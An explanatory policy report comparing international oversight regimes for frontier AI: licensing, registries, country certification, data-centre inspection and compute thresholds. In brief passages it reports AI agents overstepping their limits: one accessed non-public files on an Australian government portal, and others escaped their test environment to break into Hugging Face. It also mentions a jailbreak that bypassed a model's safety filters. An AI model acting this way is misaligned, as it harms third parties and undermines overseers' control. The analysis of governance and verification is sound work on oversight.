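# Choosing between international AI oversight regimes that cannot be combined

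## Frontier AI, oversight regimes and the choice between them

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, develop these models. Other governments have begun to ask whether national law can contain the dangers or whether states need a common system. Scholars, officials and the companies have proposed dozens of such systems. Some can operate side by side, but others are incompatible, so a government that adopts one gives up the other.

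An oversight regime is a set of rules, bodies and procedures that governments use to monitor or restrict frontier AI. Two of the simplest are licensing and a registry. Under licensing, a developer must get permission before training or releasing a covered model. A registry is an official record in which developers or states must list covered models, but it doesn't require them to get permission.

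### Deciding which models the rules cover

The frontier moves, and a definition has to move with it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by what the systems can do and sets no fixed figure for the computation behind them. It also takes in specialised models, and the agents and robots that companies build on top of models. (An AI agent is software that carries out tasks of several steps largely on its own, using tools such as a web browser.)

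A definition by capability is awkward in law. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, and a developer needs to know beforehand whether the rules apply. Many proposals therefore rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules take effect. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one elementary calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5. Take an invented training run in which 10,000 chips work for 100 days and each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second. A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, so the run uses

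10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This model would fall under a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but not one with a threshold of 10²⁶. Such thresholds are attractive because an outsider can estimate the computation used in training from just the number of chips, their speed and the running time. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Engineers find ways to get the same ability from less training, and the World Internet Conference notes that further training after the main run, and extra computation when the model answers, have made models markedly better at hard problems. A threshold that nobody revises will therefore gradually come to cover the wrong models.

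Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. If a state promises to hold its training runs below a threshold, its rivals have little reason to trust the promise unless they can check it. They might read developers' reports, visit data centres or use devices inside chips to meter computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such techniques, concludes that the international proposals depend on tools, including on-chip metering, that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on.

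### Why national rules may fall short

The basic argument for international oversight comes from economics. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) argues that dangerous capabilities in powerful AI create global externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction that causes them. The country that hosts a developer gets much of the income and tax revenue, but the harm may occur anywhere.

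In June 2026, an agent from the American company OpenAI gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the Australian government only on 10 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In July, other agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models.

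The damage in Australia was slight. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The timing matters more for the design of a regime. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that these incidents all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have come too late. Australia also had no say in how a foreign company ran its tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, studied the Hugging Face breach and found that a local failure could spread across borders. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it did not predict a severe loss of control, according to the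 United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

Another risk is relocation, the movement of AI development to places that a regime does not reach. A developer that dislikes the rules in one country can train its next model in another. The seriousness of this risk depends on how easily the work can move. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its *Preliminary Report*, puts 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. Companies cannot move that capacity abroad in a month, so the risk is mainly that they will build new capacity outside the regime's reach.

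A large state can also extend its rules beyond its borders by controlling chip exports or setting conditions on access to its market. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed that an American standards body test every frontier model, whatever its country of origin, and that models eventually be required to pass before being sold in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that Hassabis did not explain how such a body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. Conditional market access works on companies that want to sell in that market, but it does little about a developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, since no government can recall them afterwards.

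The remaining difficulty is that each state fears falling behind. A government that restricts its own developers puts itself at an immediate disadvantage, and a rival that does not may gain. Both might prefer universal restrictions to none and still refuse to go first. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that countries do not trust one another now that advanced technology has become a field of strategic competition. At the same session, President Trump attacked calls to slow down AI, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Verification can reduce this fear, because a state risks less by restricting its developers if it can see that its rival is doing the same.

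None of this proves that an international body would do better. The most popular precedent for one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. It was founded in 1957, but took on a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger verification powers in 1997. At that pace, an AI agency would still be learning to do its job decades after the release of the models it was meant to oversee.

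### The jobs a regime can do

An oversight regime can help governments learn about AI's risks, set standards, permit or forbid particular activities, inspect, respond to emergencies, or share the technology's benefits. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review by Maas and Villalobos, is the fullest survey of the proposals. It sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven institutional models. The table lists each model's main function, a familiar precedent and an objection recorded in the review.

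| Model | Main job | Precedent | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Learn what the risks are | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Researchers lack access to data and agree on less than climate scientists do |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Agree on aims and informal norms | G7, G20, OECD | A broad membership tends towards weak agreements |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Set standards and help states apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards may lag behind the technology |
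| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Permit, forbid and inspect | IAEA | States may refuse such close scrutiny, and AI differs from nuclear material |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warn of incidents and coordinate the response | Financial Stability Board | Help may come too late once a dangerous system is in use |
| International joint research | Study or build AI together | CERN, the European physics laboratory | The project may drain safety staff from developers and leak models |
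| Distribution of benefits and access | Share the technology or its proceeds | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | Sharing may spread dangerous capabilities |

The boundaries between types of regime are a matter of convenience. Ho and colleagues use four models, and make a single organisation responsible for setting standards and possibly monitoring compliance. A list from the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* has a separate heading for "red lines", or outright prohibitions.

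Proposals are harder to compare because the same name can stand for different jobs. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" usually mean inspection, but Maas and Villalobos cite the agency or its arrangements under four of their seven models. The agency also helps to regulate and runs a bank of nuclear fuel for states that need it, and its members have a convention on early notification of accidents. "Registry" has several meanings too. One proposal in the review places a registry of crucial AI systems inside a global observatory, whose purpose is to supply facts. Another would register advanced chips so that an agency can keep track of them. In October 2026 about 400 scientists asked for a registry of serious security incidents, which would record events and no models (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). A registry for enforcement cannot tolerate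 the missing entries that a registry for learning can, so it needs someone with the power to look for what developers left out.

A regime does not have to involve a new organisation. Governments can rely on the effects their own laws have abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or give an existing body new duties. Maas and Villalobos focus on new institutions, but they concede that states have lately tended to extend existing ones, and that creating new ones is not necessarily easier.

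### Who is choosing

The right regime for one government may be useless to another, because they start with different powers. A state that hosts frontier developers can give them orders. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. For such a state, the main questions are how much a regime would burden its own industry and whether its rivals would accept the same burden.

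Most states have no frontier developer. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the UN panel's count for 2025, in which institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The panel adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A state cannot license a developer it does not host, but it can set conditions for sale in its own market, take part in standards bodies and press for early warning of incidents. It also needs to work on its own incident reporting, because an international warning system can pass on only what its members collect. In a study of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

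A group of states negotiating together faces a different problem, since a regime that serves the average member well is no use if a necessary member walks out. The group must also decide whom to invite. A large group moves slowly and tends to settle on the least that everyone will accept, while a small one may leave out the states that matter most. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the 22 leaders who called in September 2026 for governments to explore a new international institution did not include those of the United States or China.

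### The order of work

Whoever is choosing, the work goes best in this order:

1. List the options, and write down for each one which job it does and what powers it needs.
2. Test feasibility. A regime is feasible if the parties can check compliance technically, officials can run it, and enough of the states whose participation it needs will accept it.
3. Test incompatibility. Two regimes are incompatible when adopting one prevents governments from adopting the other, or prevents the other from working.
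4. Fix the criteria before anyone scores the options. A negotiator who has already seen the scores can pick criteria to suit a favourite.
5. Compare the remaining rivals on those criteria, allowing for what nobody yet knows.
6. Deal with disagreement between governments that rank the rivals differently.
7. Decide when to commit. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma": by the time governments have the evidence for a decision, it may be too late to take it.

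Whoever is choosing may have to reconsider a regime they rejected as infeasible if, for example, engineers perfect a way to meter computation on the chip.

The most common mistake in choosing between oversight regimes is to ask which is best before checking whether they are incompatible. People who ask this first are assuming that they can have only one. Suppose a group of states is weighing national licensing against an international registry. If each state can license its own developers and then enter every licensed model in the registry, the group can have both, and a year spent arguing over their merits would be wasted. The two conflict only if some further fact prevents the group from having both. For example, the states whose models matter most might join the registry only if all members promise not to require prior permission.

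Many of the published options are compatible. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes three groupings of countries that might write standards for frontier AI, ranging from a circle of like-minded states to a body open to all. It calls them "not mutually exclusive" because each suits different kinds of standard. Maas and Villalobos sketch hybrids, including a single regulator that both coordinates policy and verifies compliance. These combinations are only proposals, and Maas and Villalobos's review leaves the design of the hybrids to further research. Two bodies with compatible mandates may still compete for the same few experts or for the patience of the same governments.

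Other options conflict by design. One proposal in the same review, for a Multilateral AGI Consortium, would create the world's only facility for advanced AI and forbid everyone else to build systems above a set compute threshold. A government that joined could not keep licensing private companies to train models above that threshold, so it would have to compare the two regimes and choose one. A government that wrongly assumes two regimes are incompatible gives up a useful one for no benefit, while signing two agreements that do conflict may mean that neither works.

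## National licensing and an international registry

Licensing and registration both start with a developer telling an authority who it is, what model it plans to build and how much computation the training will take. Under licensing, the developer must then wait for permission, which the authority may refuse, while under a registry it can proceed once it has filed the entry. Licensing is usually national because only a state can punish a company for proceeding without permission. States can set up an international registry without that power, but it needs some backing in national law before companies have to comply.

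### How a licence works

Lawmakers first have to decide which activity needs permission. An Institute for Law & AI memorandum on existing American powers separates three candidates: holding the hardware, creating a model and passing the model on to others. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a similar scheme with three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a data centre or cloud provider would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and a company that builds on a licensed model would need an application licence. The regulator would grant this licence automatically if the application adds no significant capability.

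The compute figure is lower than it looks, because 250 chips would reach it if each performed 400 trillion operations a second. At full capacity, those chips would need a little over three years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold this low would catch a developer who splits one run across several small sites. It would also cover many operators unconnected to frontier AI, and ControlAI would require all of them to track their hardware and check who their customers are.

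What an applicant submits depends on whether the licence is required before training or before release. Before training there is no model to test, so ControlAI asks for a detailed plan for reducing risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down. Before release the authority can examine the model itself. A release licence therefore rests on better evidence, but it comes too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach. Covering both training and release requires a submission at each stage.

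Someone then has to run the tests. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require high-risk systems to be shown safe in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A draft federal bill from Anthropic would leave the testing to outside evaluators who register with the Department of Commerce. Both groups face the same problem. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to understand why they do what they do (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). A system that passes may therefore still have dangers that the testers did not find.

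The grounds for refusal are the hardest part to write. ControlAI would forbid four things, even in models below its thresholds:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks;
- systems without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities;
- systems that can escape their environment or reach outside networks in ways the regulator considers unsafe;
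- AI that improves or develops other AI.

A regulator could apply the second ground by reading the argument and checking it for flaws. The fourth ground, taken literally, might already cover the leading companies, since AP reports that frontier models now write their own internal code.

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model on much narrower grounds. There would have to be a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. This falls short of licensing, because the government has to prove its case for stopping the model, whereas under licensing the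 developer has to prove its case for releasing it. It is often impossible to prove either case for a new model, and ControlAI's scheme would then keep the model off the market while Anthropic's would allow it.

An authority can also approve a model on conditions, for instance that only vetted customers may use it. If the developer breaks the rules, the authority can withdraw the licence. ControlAI's regulator could also delete the system and prosecute the developer. Jayapal would license the company as well as its high-risk systems, and the company would have to renew its charter every 10 years, a long time in this industry. Withdrawal works as long as the developer runs the model on its own servers. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawing the licence can't stop others from running the model, so the authority has to decide in advance whether to allow open release.

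Foreign models need a separate rule. A state can require a licence before anyone sells a foreign model on its territory, and can tell network operators to block unlicensed services. It can also accept another country's licence in place of its own tests, which leads towards certifying countries.

### How an international registry works

No international registry of frontier models operates yet, but its designers could draw on existing registers, for example the UN's public register of space objects. Under a 1970s convention, each launching state keeps its own register and sends the UN a few facts about every object, including its general function and the date and place of launch. An AI registry could work the same way, with developers filing with their own governments, which would forward the entries to an international body. If developers filed directly with that body, no government could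 withhold an entry, but the body would depend on national courts to pursue a company that refused to file.

The best guide to the registry's contents is a reporting duty that the United States once had. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the Institute for Law & AI, developers had to report how they trained a model and kept the training secure, who owned and held its weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They had to keep these reports up to date, and the duty applied as soon as a company showed that it intended to develop such a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

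A few months before Biden's order, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that a government cannot regulate models it does not know about, and that a national registry would give it that knowledge. An international registry would do the same for governments of countries with no AI developers, which now learn of new models from the press.

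Deciding who may read the registry's entries is harder between states than within one. A test result showing how well a model breaks into computers helps attackers as well as defenders. Governments will probably agree to publish the developer's name, the model, the date and the computation used, but restrict test results and the location of weights to a few officials. Even the public information would let rivals see how fast a country is moving, which some governments will not want to reveal.

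Inspectors can detect false entries by comparing them with electricity records. In the earlier hypothetical run, 10,000 chips work for 100 days and use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To appear to stay below a threshold of 10²⁵, the developer reports only 2,500 chips, which would use 8.6 × 10²⁴. If each chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, the site should draw 2.5 megawatts, but the electricity company's records will show 10. This check requires someone with the right to see the bills, and it works only for sites the authority already knows about. Chip sales, customs records and whistleblowers may reveal others.

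Developers may also leave things out because they are unsure what the law requires. The EU already requires providers of the largest models to report serious incidents. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and has not said whether it reported the breach of the Australian Medicare portal to the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty. A registry spread over dozens of legal systems would face more of this uncertainty, and its founders would need to define very clearly which models must be reported.

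Missing or false entries should have consequences, which member states would have to impose. They could fine the developer or ban the sale of unregistered models. An accurate entry may also call for action. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, proposes that reports of dangerous capabilities go to a government coordinator, who passes them to the agencies able to prepare defences.

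### What permission and notice can stop

The table follows the invented developer through both regimes, each with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Event | National licensing | International registry |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is ready to train | It waits for permission | It files an entry and starts |
| Early tests show a dangerous ability | The regulator can suspend the licence | Officials learn of it if the entry needs updating, but need another law to act |
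| An agent escapes during testing | The regulator can punish a breach of the licence's security conditions | Other states learn whose model it was |
| The developer wants to publish the weights | The regulator can refuse, but cannot recall them later | The entry shows where the weights came from |
| The developer hides the run | The run continues until somebody finds it | The run continues until somebody finds it |
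| The developer works in a country outside the regime | The regulator can only restrict sales at home | The registry has a gap |

Licensing works better than a registry when the danger is visible in advance and the developer obeys the law. It does little for foreign governments, which have to trust the regulator's claim that the tests were sound. A registry gives those governments facts they can compare with their own intelligence, but it does not let them stop anything. Many states would want both, and can have them unless the terms of one exclude the other.

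### Laws that already come close

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that present systemic risk to notify the European Commission, but not to get approval first. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP presents such risk. Under Article 52, the provider must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission publishes a list of the models it has classified as presenting systemic risk. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and, under Article 93, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties also bind foreign companies that put a model on the EU market.

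Companies covered by New York's RAISE Act must register from November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported in October 2026. As enacted, the law required developers to write a safety protocol, publish it and send it to the state's attorney general and homeland security office. According to JD Supra, they could black out trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public. An international registry could use the same arrangement for the information it makes public.

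The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would require independent third-party audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it. The law firm Faegre Drinker calls this the first such requirement in the United States. The auditors would verify that a company keeps its own safety commitments, so a company with weak commitments could pass.

Although China's rules resemble a registry on paper, they work more like a licence. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews such a service before the public can use it. The administration can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures do not apply to models that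 a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover an accident in internal testing. International comparisons can obscure the difference between filing and permission. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses a single indicator for whether a country has "approval, licensing or filing" requirements, so a country can satisfy it without any power to stop a release.

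The United States has a federal process that is voluntary in law. It is set out in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability in cyber operations. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

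Several observers doubt that the process is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework amounts to licensing. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, notes that within weeks of the order the government had used the system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it. If the critics are right, American developers face the delays of a licence without its safeguards, because outsiders cannot read the grounds for refusal.

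Congress may give the system a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme, under which no advanced model could be released without approval. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, whereas a September Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have overridden state AI laws. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for legislation on frontier models, but considers its scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president.

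### The access directive of June 2026

Ten days after the executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, the US government showed that it could control access to AI models without licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026).

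The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. According to the German Marshall Fund, researchers had shown that carefully written prompts could defeat Fable 5's filters and might make it help with cyberattacks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. The 18 days ended on 30 June, when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a small group of approved American government bodies and participants in Project Glasswing, its programme of controlled access. It re-released Fable 5 the next day, with new filters against the bypass. DW reported that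 the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The department relied on export controls, in what the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes as the first known use of its kind. The Institute for Law & AI explains that showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order could apply to a foreign engineer in the company's own offices. Export law generally exempts software that its owner has published without restrictions. The government could therefore cut off the customers of a company that kept its models on its own servers, but it would have had much more difficulty with a company that had published the weights without restrictions.

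Users around the world lost access to two models because of a decision their own governments had no part in. A licensing statute would have improved the procedure by giving Anthropic stated grounds and a route of appeal, but Washington would still have held the power over foreign users. An international registry would have changed even less, since every government already knew the two models existed. A country that depends on foreign models needs something neither regime provides by itself, such as a second supplier or a promise of notice before a cut-off.

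### Objections to licensing

Critics say that licensing protects companies that are already large, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over billions in revenue and newcomers cannot. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. It led the field at the time, which adds to the critics' suspicion. Defenders reply that a threshold can spare small firms. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only companies that make very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts.

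The strength of the objection depends on where that line falls. It is strong against Jayapal's plan, which would also require companies worth less than $1 billion to get a charter, and weak against a high revenue threshold. Against a compute threshold, its strength is somewhere in between, because a fixed figure will cover smaller firms as training runs get cheaper. No threshold helps a challenger that grows large enough to compete with the leaders, because that is when it needs its first licence.

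The other common complaint is delay. While the White House was preparing its order, industry representatives argued that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Supporters of review answer that the government can start its tests while the developer finishes its own, and Executive Order 14409 lets developers approach officials about models under development. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, adds that the United States has long regulated products that affect health and safety before they go on sale.

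A deadline limits the delay, but the law must also say what happens when the regulator misses it. If the application is then approved by default, an understaffed regulator ends up registering models rather than licensing them, whereas default refusal means that a backlog can ban models without anyone having voted to ban them. Updates raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since developers change their models constantly and someone has to judge which changes need a new licence.

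A licensing scheme in the United States could also be challenged in court. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine possible challenges based on the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fourteenth Amendment, and administrative law. Any group of countries that relies on American licensing should allow for the chance that judges narrow it.

### Objections to a registry, and Fusco's alternative

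The main objection to a registry is that it only records danger. A developer could correctly register a model that helps people build weapons and release it the next day. Supporters answer that governments cannot act on what they do not know, and that registration can trigger other laws, as notification does in the EU. This answer holds only where such laws exist, because officials elsewhere would know about the danger but have no power to act on it.

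Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia has proposed a regime between the two. In a paper of 16 November 2026, which Biometric Update summarises, he argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone has committed an offence or had an incident to report, so a law that waits for harm acts too late. He nevertheless rejects licensing. If a model has serious cyber capability and people are foreseeably exposed to it, the developer would have to notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access. Models that did not meet both conditions would carry no extra duties, which would spare small developers and legitimate security research.

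Fusco would rate the model as the developer will deploy it, with its tools and safeguards, and rate it again after an update or if those safeguards fail. Under such a rule, the jailbreak of Fable 5 would have led to a new assessment, and perhaps to narrower access for some users, before anyone resorted to a ban based on nationality. Evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep secret any finding that could help an attacker.

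Fusco's scheme is quicker than licensing and requires more of developers than a bare registry does. It is weakest when a developer misjudges its own model, or pretends to, because the developer can still release the model unless the regulator has a separate power to stop it. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report, but other governments learn nothing from a notice that only one regulator may read. To make the scheme international, regulators would have to share at least part of what they receive, including with rival governments.

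## Country certification, inspection, limits on development, and joint projects

Under both licensing and a registry, foreign governments depend on what a developer or its national regulator tells them. Four other kinds of regime reduce that dependence. An international body can check that a country regulates its developers properly, or send its own inspectors to data centres. States can agree on limits that no developer may pass without further tests. They can also build the most advanced models together, which leaves fewer projects to watch.

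### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would assess national regulators, which would continue to assess companies and models.

The organisation would write minimum standards with those regulators. It would then check whether each state had put the standards into law and could enforce them, and a state with good laws but an inactive regulator would fail. The enforcement check follows the practice of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, which rates countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their laws.

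The standards could require national licensing. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a certified state would license models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the larger companies that train models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The data centres would have to account for every such chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers. A state that already licenses its developers would have done much of what certification requires.

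If a state failed the audit, the organisation would withhold its certificate but impose no penalties itself. Members would use their own laws to ban imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

In a stronger version, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, and every government hopes another will make it. If the restrictions are already law, a government would instead need to act to avoid punishing the offender. If a state with a large market left, the remaining members would have to cut off trade with it or weaken their laws, and Trager and colleagues accept that the regime might not survive this.

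Aviation and shipping already work in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each state oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results. If the United States finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines, and China and the European Union have related policies. The International Maritime Organization also audits states, and other countries' ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that fails. In both industries, countries with large markets enforce the standards using information from the international body. That body also helps states pass. For example, after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries went there to train local staff.

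The record of these bodies looks good but is hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO began, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engineering also made aircraft far safer over those 75 years, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the audits. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but a country can comply and still have as much money laundering as before.

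The comparison with aviation is weakest on border enforcement. Officials can refuse to let an aeroplane land, but a model reaches its users over a network, and a factory can use one to design a part without leaving any trace in the part. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. An import ban, like any other condition on market access, would not keep out published weights.

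The threat to refuse a certificate is also most credible against the states that contribute least to frontier AI. Other countries lose little by barring a small country's airlines, but members that refused a certificate to the United States or China would lose access to many of the best models.

The regime would also cover only civilian AI, which here means all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. The reasons were that companies were producing nearly all the leading models, civilian regulation had working precedents, and arms control is slow. But a government could move its riskiest work into the defence ministry and keep its certificate. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the certification plan, returned to this problem a year later. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and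 Trager, 2024) concludes that civilian regimes of this type are useful but would not stop a military race.

Members gain access to one another's markets and some assurance that foreign competitors face similar rules. A small state could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, which would cost less than building its own agency. For states with frontier developers, a greater benefit may be that only their own officials would see inside the laboratories.

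Some secrets could still leak through the standards. If a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the threshold should fall, but explaining why would alert the company's rivals. The IAEA had a similar problem when it began to use material from national intelligence services. It let only a few staff see the material, made them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished breaches. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why, although other members would have less reason to accept it.

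Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in 1944. In September 2026, three years after the proposal, world leaders were still only calling on governments to explore a new institution.

### Inspecting the data centres

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would examine companies and their computing facilities directly. He treats this as different from country certification only in degree, because the agency would also develop common standards for national rules.

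Those rules would come first. A developer would notify its government before a frontier training run and, as risks grew, submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. It would protect the model's weights against theft, and large data centres would report how customers used their facilities. Independent testers would examine the model during training and before release. The agency would turn the best national practice into shared standards, which Belfield calls safeguards, the IAEA's term, and check that states and companies followed them.

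The checks would start with paper and become more intrusive:

1. Officials compare what companies have published with what they promised, with national law and with the findings of outside testers.
2. Auditors monitor chips remotely. In one proposed method, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use and nothing about the work it is doing.
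3. Inspectors visit data centres to see whether anyone has tampered with the chips and whether the equipment matches the usage reports.

Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the agency.

Following the IAEA's model, the agency would promote AI as well as police it, by helping members acquire skills, computing capacity and access to models. Countries with no frontier developer would get this help in return for accepting the rules.

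For enforcement, Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified their system for regulating frontier AI. The first stage would register each advanced chip under a unique number. Later stages would record every transfer and add random audits and on-chip security features. Inspectors could check the chip register against an international registry of models.

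The plan relies on chips because so few companies can make them. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Frontier training also needs sites that are hard to hide. Belfield estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4, and draw 5 gigawatts, enough for a city of a million people. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train with far less computation or to spread a run over many small sites.

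A ban on chip imports puts little pressure on a state that can make its own chips or has already bought enough, and even less on the United States. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that the United States can enforce its export controls because chipmakers elsewhere depend on American design software. The agreement would need the United States to enforce it, and no one could enforce it against the United States.

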